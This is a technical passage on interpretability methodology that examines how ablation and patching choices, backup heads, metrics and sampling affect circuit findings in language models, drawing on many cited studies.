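On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues tried to find the eight known backup heads among the 141 heads outside the primary set. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest, so guessing gives 0.5.

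| Ranking method | Recovery score |
| --- | --- |
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Comparing the model with and without the name-movers seems to matter more than how the effect is measured. Ranking the heads by the difference in AtP\* between the two states gave a score of 0.938.

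However, the test favours methods that remove the name-movers, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name-movers and measuring what the other heads contributed. The test that holds heads at their clean outputs doesn't depend on which heads were labelled as backups. With the name-movers removed, holding the eight top-ranked heads lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

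Removing the name-movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, so interactions account for almost half of the damage.

The result also depends on removing the name-movers first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, the damage they caused and how much they changed the output. When these sets replaced the name-movers as the primary set, the recovery score averaged only 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name-movers, not to damage in general.

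The evidence from other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the growth scores with a separate measure of how much each head compensates, in 12 tests covering four kinds of heads. The two rankings agreed more often than not in 11 of the tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, they used the method to add missing heads to circuits that copy repeated text. The added heads worked better than random ones in all eight models, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

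To use the method, a researcher must also choose the primary set. For the IOI task, years of earlier work had identified the name-movers. In a new circuit, the researcher would first have to find the main components, and ablation alone can miss components like the name-movers.

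## Does the result depend on how the component is removed?

When researchers ablate a component, they replace its output with another value, which later layers still receive. The result therefore reflects both the loss of the original value and the effect of the new one.

Suppose a component outputs 11 when the answer is "Paris" and 9 when it is "Rome", equally often. Its output is then a constant 10 plus a signal of 1 or −1. On a prompt about Paris, the standard replacements have different consequences:

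| Replacement | New value | Constant | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | lost | lost |
| Mean | 10 | intact | lost |
| Resample, from a prompt about Rome | 9 | intact | reversed |

Zero ablation is the hardest to interpret, because the later layers were trained with the constant part of the component's output always present. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show the problem in a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so they knew what every connection did. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves them unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeroing it deletes them and breaks the program.

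Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model and a similar one, and none had fully recovered the correct circuit. But the methods used resampling, while the "correct" circuit was the one needed under zero ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the type of ablation and had every method remove single connections.

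Mean ablation keeps the constant but can insert a value that the component never takes, like the 10 in the example. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) examined the individual numbers that make up a head's output. Most were spread evenly around zero, but a minority were not, and some had two common values, neither of them zero. They therefore proposed "peak ablation", which replaces each number with its most common value.

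Replacing a random half of these numbers in Mistral 7B with the peak value lowered next-token accuracy from 60% to 51%. The mean lowered it to 50% and zero to 48%. Resampling lowered it to between 18% and 27%, though the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text. No constant was best in every test. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zero did the least damage of the three once 90% of the numbers had been ablated.

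Resampling replaces a component's value with one it produces on another input, which can carry wrong information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the example of a model with two possible inputs, two possible answers and one component that tells the inputs apart. If the model lost only that component's information, it should give each answer a probability of 50%. If it receives the component's value for the other input, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing.

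*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) favours replacing a component's output with its value on another input, citing the argument that zeros and means take the model too far from activations that can occur. Li and Janson doubt that any replacement avoids this problem, because the values inside a network nearly determine one another. If one head's output comes from a prompt about Rome and every other head's output comes from a prompt about Paris, that combination also never occurred in training.

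### A large effect with no sign of content

The first study in Yavuz's paper, which came before the twelve-neuron experiment on *The Lion King*, shows how misleading zero ablation can be. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", and measured the margin between the two letters. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 MLP neurons from two layers: the six whose removal lowered the margin most, and six more with the next-highest estimated effects. Zeroing all 12 at the last token lowered the margin by 27%.

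These neurons passed the usual tests. Zeroing 12 random neurons had practically no effect. The sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted the effect of each subset almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$), and no pair interacted measurably. Rephrasing the questions barely changed the ranking of the subsets. Zeroing neurons chosen using the original questions lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. When Yavuz repeated the selection on the new questions, the strongest single neuron for every question was the same one as before.

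Yavuz then replaced the 12 values with those from other capital questions. The margin changed by about 1% at most, even when the other question had a different correct letter. The neurons' values were nearly the same on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model needs this nearly constant signal for its usual margin, but Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carry anything specific to Paris or Stockholm. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B behaved similarly. Zeroing them ruined the model, but fixing them at their averages did no harm.

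A constant signal can't favour the right answer directly, because the right letter is sometimes A and sometimes B. If the neurons just added 1 to the logit of A, zeroing them would hurt on some questions and help on others. The signal probably acts through later layers, perhaps by strengthening something they compute from the question.

The neurons could still carry information that this test can't detect, because all the replacement values came from questions on the same topic in the same format. For example, if the neurons respond to multiple-choice questions in general, their values would look constant here. Using replacement values from prompts without answer options would test this.

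Zero ablation can also find neurons whose values depend on the question. In the second study, Yavuz used it to choose a separate group of neurons for each two-step question. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing such a group lowered the margin by 131% of its original size, and replacing its values with those from another question lowered it by 137%. Zeroing alone could not have distinguished these neurons from the ones in the first study.

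### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson propose choosing the replacement by its effect on the model. Optimal ablation sets a component to the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_a(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's usual prediction for input $x$, and $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities in $M_a(x)$ are from those in $M(x)$, and is zero if they are the same. Li and Janson start with $a$ at the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

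No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can't do better than the best constant. Resampling picks a value at random, so its expected damage is an average over values that each do at least as much damage as $a^*$. Because $a^*$ reveals nothing about the input either, Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. (In their terms, this includes the harm from deleting a constant that later layers rely on.)

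Across all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the two-name task, optimal ablation of the median component did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. This suggests most of the importance the standard methods assign to a typical component comes from the replacement value.

The results are closer when the replacement comes from the same sentence with different names. The median component then had 89% as much effect under optimal ablation as under this replacement. But the average effect over all components was less than an eighth as large under optimal ablation, so the two methods must give very different results for some of the components with the largest effects.

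The choice of ablation method also affects how well a small circuit seems to explain the task. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, ablating all the others. With optimal ablation, the remaining error was 32% lower than with values from the changed-name sentences, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling.

Besides removing a component, a fitted constant might also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally rely on, as Li and Janson acknowledge. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model with many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a reason to doubt their view, at least on this task. Optimal ablation also doesn't correct for self-repair. It measures how well the model can do without a component's information, so a component with a good backup will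 still look unimportant.

### Breaking a run or restoring one

The direction of patching matters, as it does with the AND and OR gates. Breaking a component in a clean run tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two tests as symmetric.

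A component can be sufficient to restore a behaviour that also depends on other components. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word stops the model from giving this answer. Restoring only the neuron's value from the clean run recovers the answer, because the clean run used both words and the head to compute that value.

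Restoring connections one at a time can also make the result depend on their order. Suppose a component needs two inputs, and a search leaves a connection restored even when restoring it has no visible effect. Chen and colleagues point out that restoring the first input changes nothing, so the search treats it as irrelevant and leaves it out of the circuit. Restoring the second then repairs the answer, so only the second ends up in the circuit. Like Chen and colleagues, *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends combining the two directions to recover both kinds of gate.

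A patch can raise the margin between the correct and wrong answers' logits by damaging the model. In a corrupted run, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit. A patch that disrupts the model indiscriminately tends to lower that logit, which raises the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

### Noise, names and probabilities

Patching results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two common methods. One swaps key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the vectors that represent the key words.

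Zhang and Nanda first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. When they corrupted the input with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which suggests that the model retrieves facts there. When they swapped words instead, the peak was barely visible. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. They don't conclude that the noise result is false, and in some arithmetic tasks word swaps gave the sharper peaks.

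On the two-name task, noise appears to disrupt the mechanism itself. In clean runs, the name-mover heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads attended to "John" as they normally would to "Mary". When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name-movers recovered the whole margin after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

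The results also depended on which words were corrupted. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected at most one of the three name-movers when they corrupted the second "John", but all three with almost every combination of method and measure when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary".

A poor measure can miss components that work against the answer. After the swap, the model gave the original name a probability of only 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most that much. Patching one of the two copy-suppression heads lowered the probability by 0.022, short of the detection cut-off of about 0.027, so measuring probability missed this head, while measuring the margin detected it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original name's probability was 0.0005, and measuring probability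 missed both heads. Measuring the margin detected both, since the margin has no such lower limit.

### How much of the behaviour does a circuit explain?

Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and calculating how much of the model's margin between the right and wrong answers remains. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues found that small changes to the test could push this score above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit's margin for the right name is larger than the whole model's, and a negative score means the circuit ranks the wrong name higher.

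Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating heads at every position in the text gave lower scores than ablating them only where the circuit didn't use them. The score also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and the number of sentences used to calculate the mean. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had used the same combination of choices.

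Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the whole model has margins of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 1. The average margins are 2.25 and 2, which gives a score of 89%. The scores for the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the separate percentages instead gave a substantially higher score.

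Scores for single prompts varied widely, with some in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. Their measure also divides the circuit's response by the model's, and the worst scores tended to occur where the model's response was small. For example, if the model's margin is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, although the two margins differ by less than one logit.

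This explains the extreme values better than the general spread. Miller and colleagues found that scores differed by up to 50 percentage points for the middle half of the prompts. Plotting the circuit's margin against the model's for each prompt would avoid the division and show how much of this spread is real disagreement.

### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as a statistical problem. A connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can only estimate its average from a sample. The search keeps the connections with the highest estimates. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects for every connection in GPT-2 small on the two-name task and found that they varied greatly between prompts, so sampling can cause error even without the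 approximations that most searches use.

When a cut-off determines which connections a circuit includes, small errors in their estimated effects can change the circuit. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.20 and 0.19, each with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and the circuit can include only one. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the weaker connection will rank higher in 47% of samples. With 10,000 prompts, it will still rank higher in 24%.

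Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole circuit search on 100 resampled datasets for each task, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They also rephrased prompts, varied the strength of the corruption and changed how they combined the effects. Nearly every kind of change produced very different circuits. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how stable the circuit is.

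Méloux and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues (2024) developed hypothesis tests for whether a given circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Passing such a test does not show that another sample of prompts would have led to the same circuit, because a different circuit could also pass.

Better estimates can reduce some of the instability. A widely used method, EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, averages the gradient over these steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in a connection's activation. This can credit a connection for a change that had no effect on the output. Suppose the gradient is 1 in the first half of the steps and 0 in the second, and the activation rises by 2 entirely in the second half. The method gives a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, although the activation changed only while the gradient was 0.

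Wu and colleagues multiply each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step, which gives 0 in this example. They tested both methods on samples of 1,000 prompts. The circuits their method found overlapped from one sample to another at least as much as the other method's, and often more.

The wording of prompts affects the result even with larger samples and better estimates. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts that required GPT-2 small to match a verb to a singular or plural noun. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. An average over both groups could therefore describe a circuit that the model uses for neither.

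Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. They also tested models trained to have sparse connections, since sparsity might force all the templates through one circuit, but found no strong evidence that it solved the problem.

### Checks for an ablation experiment

These results justify several checks, each of which catches a different error:

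- Test several doses. A single ablation can miss a neuron that has an effect only above a threshold, and it can't distinguish a sudden response from a gradual one.
- Report a continuous measure, preferably the margin, alongside accuracy. Accuracy can hide a large loss that stops just short of flipping the answer, or give all the credit to the component that happens to tip the balance.
- Ablate random components from the same layers. If they do as much damage, the effect isn't specific to the chosen ones. Yavuz used one random group per question, but many groups would show how often an effect of that size arises by chance.
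- Insert values from other prompts of the same kind. This catches the error in Yavuz's first study, where a nearly constant signal could pass for knowledge of the answer.
- Test on new prompts, including new wordings. Components with the largest measured effects often owe part of their rank to luck, and a circuit found with one template may not work for another.
- Show the result for each prompt. An average can hide prompts on which the ablation helps, and it can make a series of sudden jumps at different doses look like a smooth decline.

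## When can a behaviour be credited to a single unit?

Researchers often sum up an experiment by saying what a unit does, for example that a head moves names, a neuron detects beds, or certain layers store facts. Such a statement can mean five different things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

| Claim about the unit | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| It responds to X | Its activity on a wide sample of inputs, with and without X |
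| It is necessary for X | Removing it from the intact model stops X |
| It is sufficient for X | Inserting its value where X is absent produces X, or X survives the loss of everything else |
| Nothing else could do X | A thorough search finds no other way for the network to do X |
| It does nothing else | Removing it leaves a wide range of other behaviours unchanged |

The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are necessary for almost everything the model writes, but their values barely change with the input text. In GPT-2 small, one name-mover head can by itself restore much of the correct name's margin on a corrupted prompt, yet removing it from the intact model has little effect.

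A unit can be necessary to a trained network without being irreplaceable. An ablation only shows how well the network performs before its remaining weights are retrained. Meyes and colleagues removed about 80% of the filters in the most important layers of a deep image classifier. Further training brought its accuracy back to within 4 percentage points of the original, so other filters could learn to do the work of those removed.

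One good experiment can show that a unit is necessary for a behaviour on the prompts tested, but no experiment can prove that nothing else could produce the behaviour or that the unit does nothing else, because there are always more combinations of units and more behaviours to try.

### Selective units in image classifiers

An early dispute was about whether a network needs the units that respond to a single class of images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's selectivity as

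$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time in three networks and compared each unit's selectivity with the damage to the network's test loss. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation was close to zero, at 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, meaning that more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, removing selective units was no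 more harmful than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even make a network worse, and that focusing on them to understand a network could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that an average over all classes hides the damage to particular classes. They removed one unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Those two classes alone account for half of the overall drop. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs.

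Accuracy averaged over all classes can hide the effect of removing a selective unit. A unit with a selectivity of 1 outputs zero for every class but one, so setting it to zero can affect only that class. Even if the network could no longer recognise that class, its accuracy over 365 equally common classes would fall by at most 0.27 percentage points. With ten classes the limit is 10 points, so averaging is a weaker explanation for the results on digits and CIFAR-10.

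Zhou and colleagues' measure has the opposite bias, because they looked for the class that lost the most accuracy. Suppose that removing a unit changed whether a random 4% of pictures were classified correctly, with as many becoming right as wrong. With 200 test pictures per class, as in the places dataset, the worst-hit of the 365 classes would still lose about 4 points by chance. The measured losses were larger. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points, and in the examples the damaged classes matched what the unit responds to, which chance would not explain. On ImageNet, with 50 test pictures per class and a thousand classes, chance alone would produce a worst loss of about 9 points, so single large drops there are weaker evidence.

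The two sets of results are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say. They too found that selective units matter less for overall accuracy, but that removing one causes a larger loss in the class it affects most. Selectivity therefore helps predict which classes will lose accuracy. It doesn't show that one unit is indispensable even for those classes, since the network without its bed unit still recognised most of the bedrooms it had recognised before. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

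Morcos and colleagues warned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. Several of the 365 classes share the feature "bed", so a unit could respond only to beds and still have a moderate class selectivity score.

### One transistor, one game

A unit can pass the tests for necessity and specificity and still be mislabelled, like the "Donkey Kong transistors" in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* One reason is that testing only a few behaviours can make a general part look specific. Suppose a transistor performs a step that 30% of games need. If a researcher tests three games, the chance that exactly one needs it is $3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^2$, or 44%. With twenty games, the chance is below 1%. The same problem arises in language models, where researchers usually test a circuit on far fewer than twenty tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures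 the specificity of circuits on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

A longer list would not solve the whole problem. Suppose Donkey Kong were the only game that used a certain instruction. The transistor behind that instruction would then be necessary for Donkey Kong and no other game, but its function would still be to carry out the instruction. Ablation can show which behaviours depend on a part, but the right way to describe the part may not involve behaviours at all. In the processor, the mistake could be seen by checking the engineer's diagram, but nobody has such a diagram for a language model.

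### When "no change without it" fails

Philosophers have long known of two kinds of case that cause problems for David Lewis's test of whether an effect would have happened without its supposed cause. Close analogues of both occur in neural networks.

In the usual example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, the breaking is overdetermined. The bottle would still have broken with only one of the throws, so neither throw counts as a cause under the test. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's arrives just after the bottle has broken, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without it.

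*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this literature to interpretability. Mueller argues that experiments on one component at a time will systematically miss causes when several components are each enough to produce the effect. Because the error is systematic, repeating the experiments on more prompts would not help.

Measuring the margin instead of the answer removes some of the difficulty. When ten equal units add 0.2 each to a margin of 1.5, the right answer is overdetermined, but removing any one of them still lowers the margin by 0.2. Preemption is harder to deal with because, when the name-movers in GPT-2 small are missing, the backup heads restore the margin itself.

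Lewis's partial solution was to let causation run through a chain of steps, each dependent on the one before. This suits the name-movers well. They add a term to the final residual stream, and the margin depends on that term once the later heads have produced their outputs. This second dependence is the direct effect, which is large for the name-movers even though removing them changes the margin little.

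However, chains can also connect a component to behaviour that doesn't change when the component is removed. Suppose head A excites neuron B, which raises the margin by 1, but A also directly lowers the margin by 1. Removing A changes B, and changing B changes the margin, but removing A leaves the margin unchanged. A researcher who tested each link separately would draw a circuit in which A promotes the answer. Mueller lists this as a second problem for interpretability, because many circuit diagrams rest on links tested this way.

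Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl later developed a test of whether the effect depends on the cause when certain other things are held fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, a researcher may hold those things only at their actual values. The name-movers in GPT-2 small pass this test, because removing them sharply lowered the margin when Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their clean outputs. For the two rocks that hit together, this version counts the pair of throws as the cause and each throw as part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier version would count each throw as a cause in its own right.

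Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) turned this into a measure of credit. If at least $k$ other things would have to change before the effect depended on a given cause, that cause has a responsibility of

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

In the example with ten units, seven others must be removed before removing any one unit changes the answer, so each has a responsibility of 1/8. On a prompt with a margin of 0.1, the same unit with the same contribution of 0.2 would have a responsibility of 1. A unit's credit for an answer therefore depends partly on the size of the margin. A researcher who wants to describe the unit itself should report its contribution to the margin.

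### Several circuits for one task

The claim that nothing else could do X has fared worst in experiments. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm could fit. The usual criteria for a good explanation were not enough to settle on one.

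Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same thing in GPT-2 on the two-name task. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who sorted circuits into AND and OR gates.) They searched for a sheaf, their term for a set of connections that can do the task with every other connection in the model set to zero. The search gives each connection an adjustable score and trains the scores to keep accuracy high and the set small. To find a second sheaf, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first.

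The two sheaves in their main example contain 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence, but they share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in either. As the researchers collected 20 sheaves, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a sheaf with three connections, and when they barred any one of the three, the search still found good alternatives.

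A control experiment by Chen, Jin and colleagues makes it hard to accept their claim that these mechanisms, unlike backup heads, coexist in the model's normal operation. When they removed the first sheaf from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial to the second sheaf, or the rest of the model overwhelms its effect. In both cases, the second sheaf does the task when the other 96% of the model's connections are switched off, which is far from normal operation, and not in the background of the full model, where removing the first sheaf would reveal it.

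Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, but the sheaves share twice as many, despite the penalty. This could reflect a small common core, or just a few connections that almost any working route must use.

A deeper worry is that searching over connections is a kind of training. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a large image network with random weights contains a subnetwork that classifies ImageNet pictures about as well as a smaller trained network. Nobody would credit the random network with that ability before the search. Choosing 1,200 connections out of 32,500 gives the search a lot of freedom, and the task is only to pick which of two names should score higher. Running the same search on an untrained GPT-2 would show how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the search.

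The experiment refutes the claim that only one set of connections could do the task, but it is much weaker evidence of which connections the intact model uses. Yavuz's separate groups of neurons, each able to flip an answer, are better evidence of this in one respect, because the rest of the model was still running.

A model can also use different mechanisms for different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups the examples before looking for circuits, because pooling them can blend several mechanisms into one. In one example with Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on arithmetic problems with three numbers also worked on problems with two, but the circuit found on problems with two numbers did not work on problems with three. It would therefore be misleading to call either one "the arithmetic circuit".

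### Finding a fact and editing it

If a layer stores a fact, editing that layer should be the easiest way to change the fact. Working from this idea in 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues located facts by adding noise to the subject of a sentence and restoring clean activations. The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network. When they edited the weights of one such layer to replace a fact with a false statement, the model repeated that statement.

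In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether facts that show a strong restoration effect at a given layer are also the easiest to edit there, as they should be if the reasoning is right. They found essentially no relation. Edits often worked well in layers where restoration had shown little effect for that fact. They also tried several other versions of the editing task, and in one of them stronger restoration effects did accompany more successful edits. Even there, which layer they had edited predicted success far better than where the fact seemed to be.

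The result is less strange given that the two experiments test different things, and neither shows that the fact is stored in one place. Restoring a layer's clean activation shows that the activation is sufficient to bring back the old answer, while editing shows that changed weights are sufficient to produce a new one. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so many layers could insert a new answer, whether or not they helped produce the old one.

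In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch worked out the best possible edit at a given set of locations and found that editing randomly chosen locations could work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit at the predicted location is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is localised there, unless equally optimised edits fail elsewhere.

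Guo, Syed and colleagues got more hopeful results in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) by editing only the components that appear to look a fact up, and not those that merely affect the output. These edits held up better when the question came in a different format, and the model was slower to relearn what it had lost. If these results hold, location does matter for editing, but tests of the output alone are a poor way to find the right components. Evaluating an edit also requires more than checking whether the model repeats the new answer.

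Recent work on single neurons also suggests that facts are spread across many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret what they contributed, even though none was necessary alone. In *Part 2* (2026), they studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A wrong answer after an intervention therefore does not prove that the intervention acted on the place where the knowledge was stored.

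### The case for neurons

None of this shows that single neurons are the wrong thing to study. Researchers moved away from them because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into more meaningful features. Several papers from 2026 argue that this move was premature.

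Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked the MLP neurons by estimated effect, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest. If $m$ is the margin between the two verb forms, they scored a circuit $C$ by

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

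where $m(M)$ is the average margin of the whole model, $m(\varnothing)$ is the margin with all the candidate neurons ablated, and $m(\overline{C})$ is the margin with only the circuit ablated. Suppose that the margin is 4 in the whole model and 0 with every candidate ablated. A circuit that keeps a margin of 3.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95. If the model without the circuit has a margin of 0.2, the completeness is 0.05. Despite its name, a good completeness score is a low one.

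Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal scores of 1 and 0. This is a very small share of the candidates, since Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons and the method counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. The circuits were about as compact as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier researchers had found neurons unsuitable partly because they used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream, and circuits made from those coordinates were about a hundred times larger.

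Faithfulness is evidence that the group is sufficient, at least with the attention heads still running, and completeness is evidence that it is necessary. Neither score applies to individual neurons, and a low completeness score does not rule out a second circuit. In GPT-2, removing either sheaf reduced the model to guessing, so both sheaves passed a similar test. The test set was also small, with 40 sentence pairs for each of four templates.

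Arora and colleagues studied questions that take two steps, such as finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, including the step from the city to its state, and changing these neurons' values changed the model's answer. Changing a small set of neurons can therefore be enough to redirect one step. This result comes closer than a circuit score does to crediting a behaviour to identifiable units.

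Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October 2026, treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles", each with its own role. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

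Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation can be and still count. If the hypothesis is right, it mostly supports the claim that a neuron responds to one kind of thing, and gives some support to the claim that the neuron does nothing else. It does not show that the neuron is necessary. Even Goodfire's *Lion King* demonstration showed only that a group of 18 neurons was necessary for one answer, not that any single neuron was.

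The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more direct evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations in each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of what each neuron does. A judge model that read only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to.

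A harder test was to ablate a neuron and replace its output with values that a model predicted from the neuron's description. On text that activates the neurons strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The test connects what a neuron responds to with what it contributes, which the early work on selectivity could not do. The remaining 27% may come from poor predictions or from roles that the description leaves out. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

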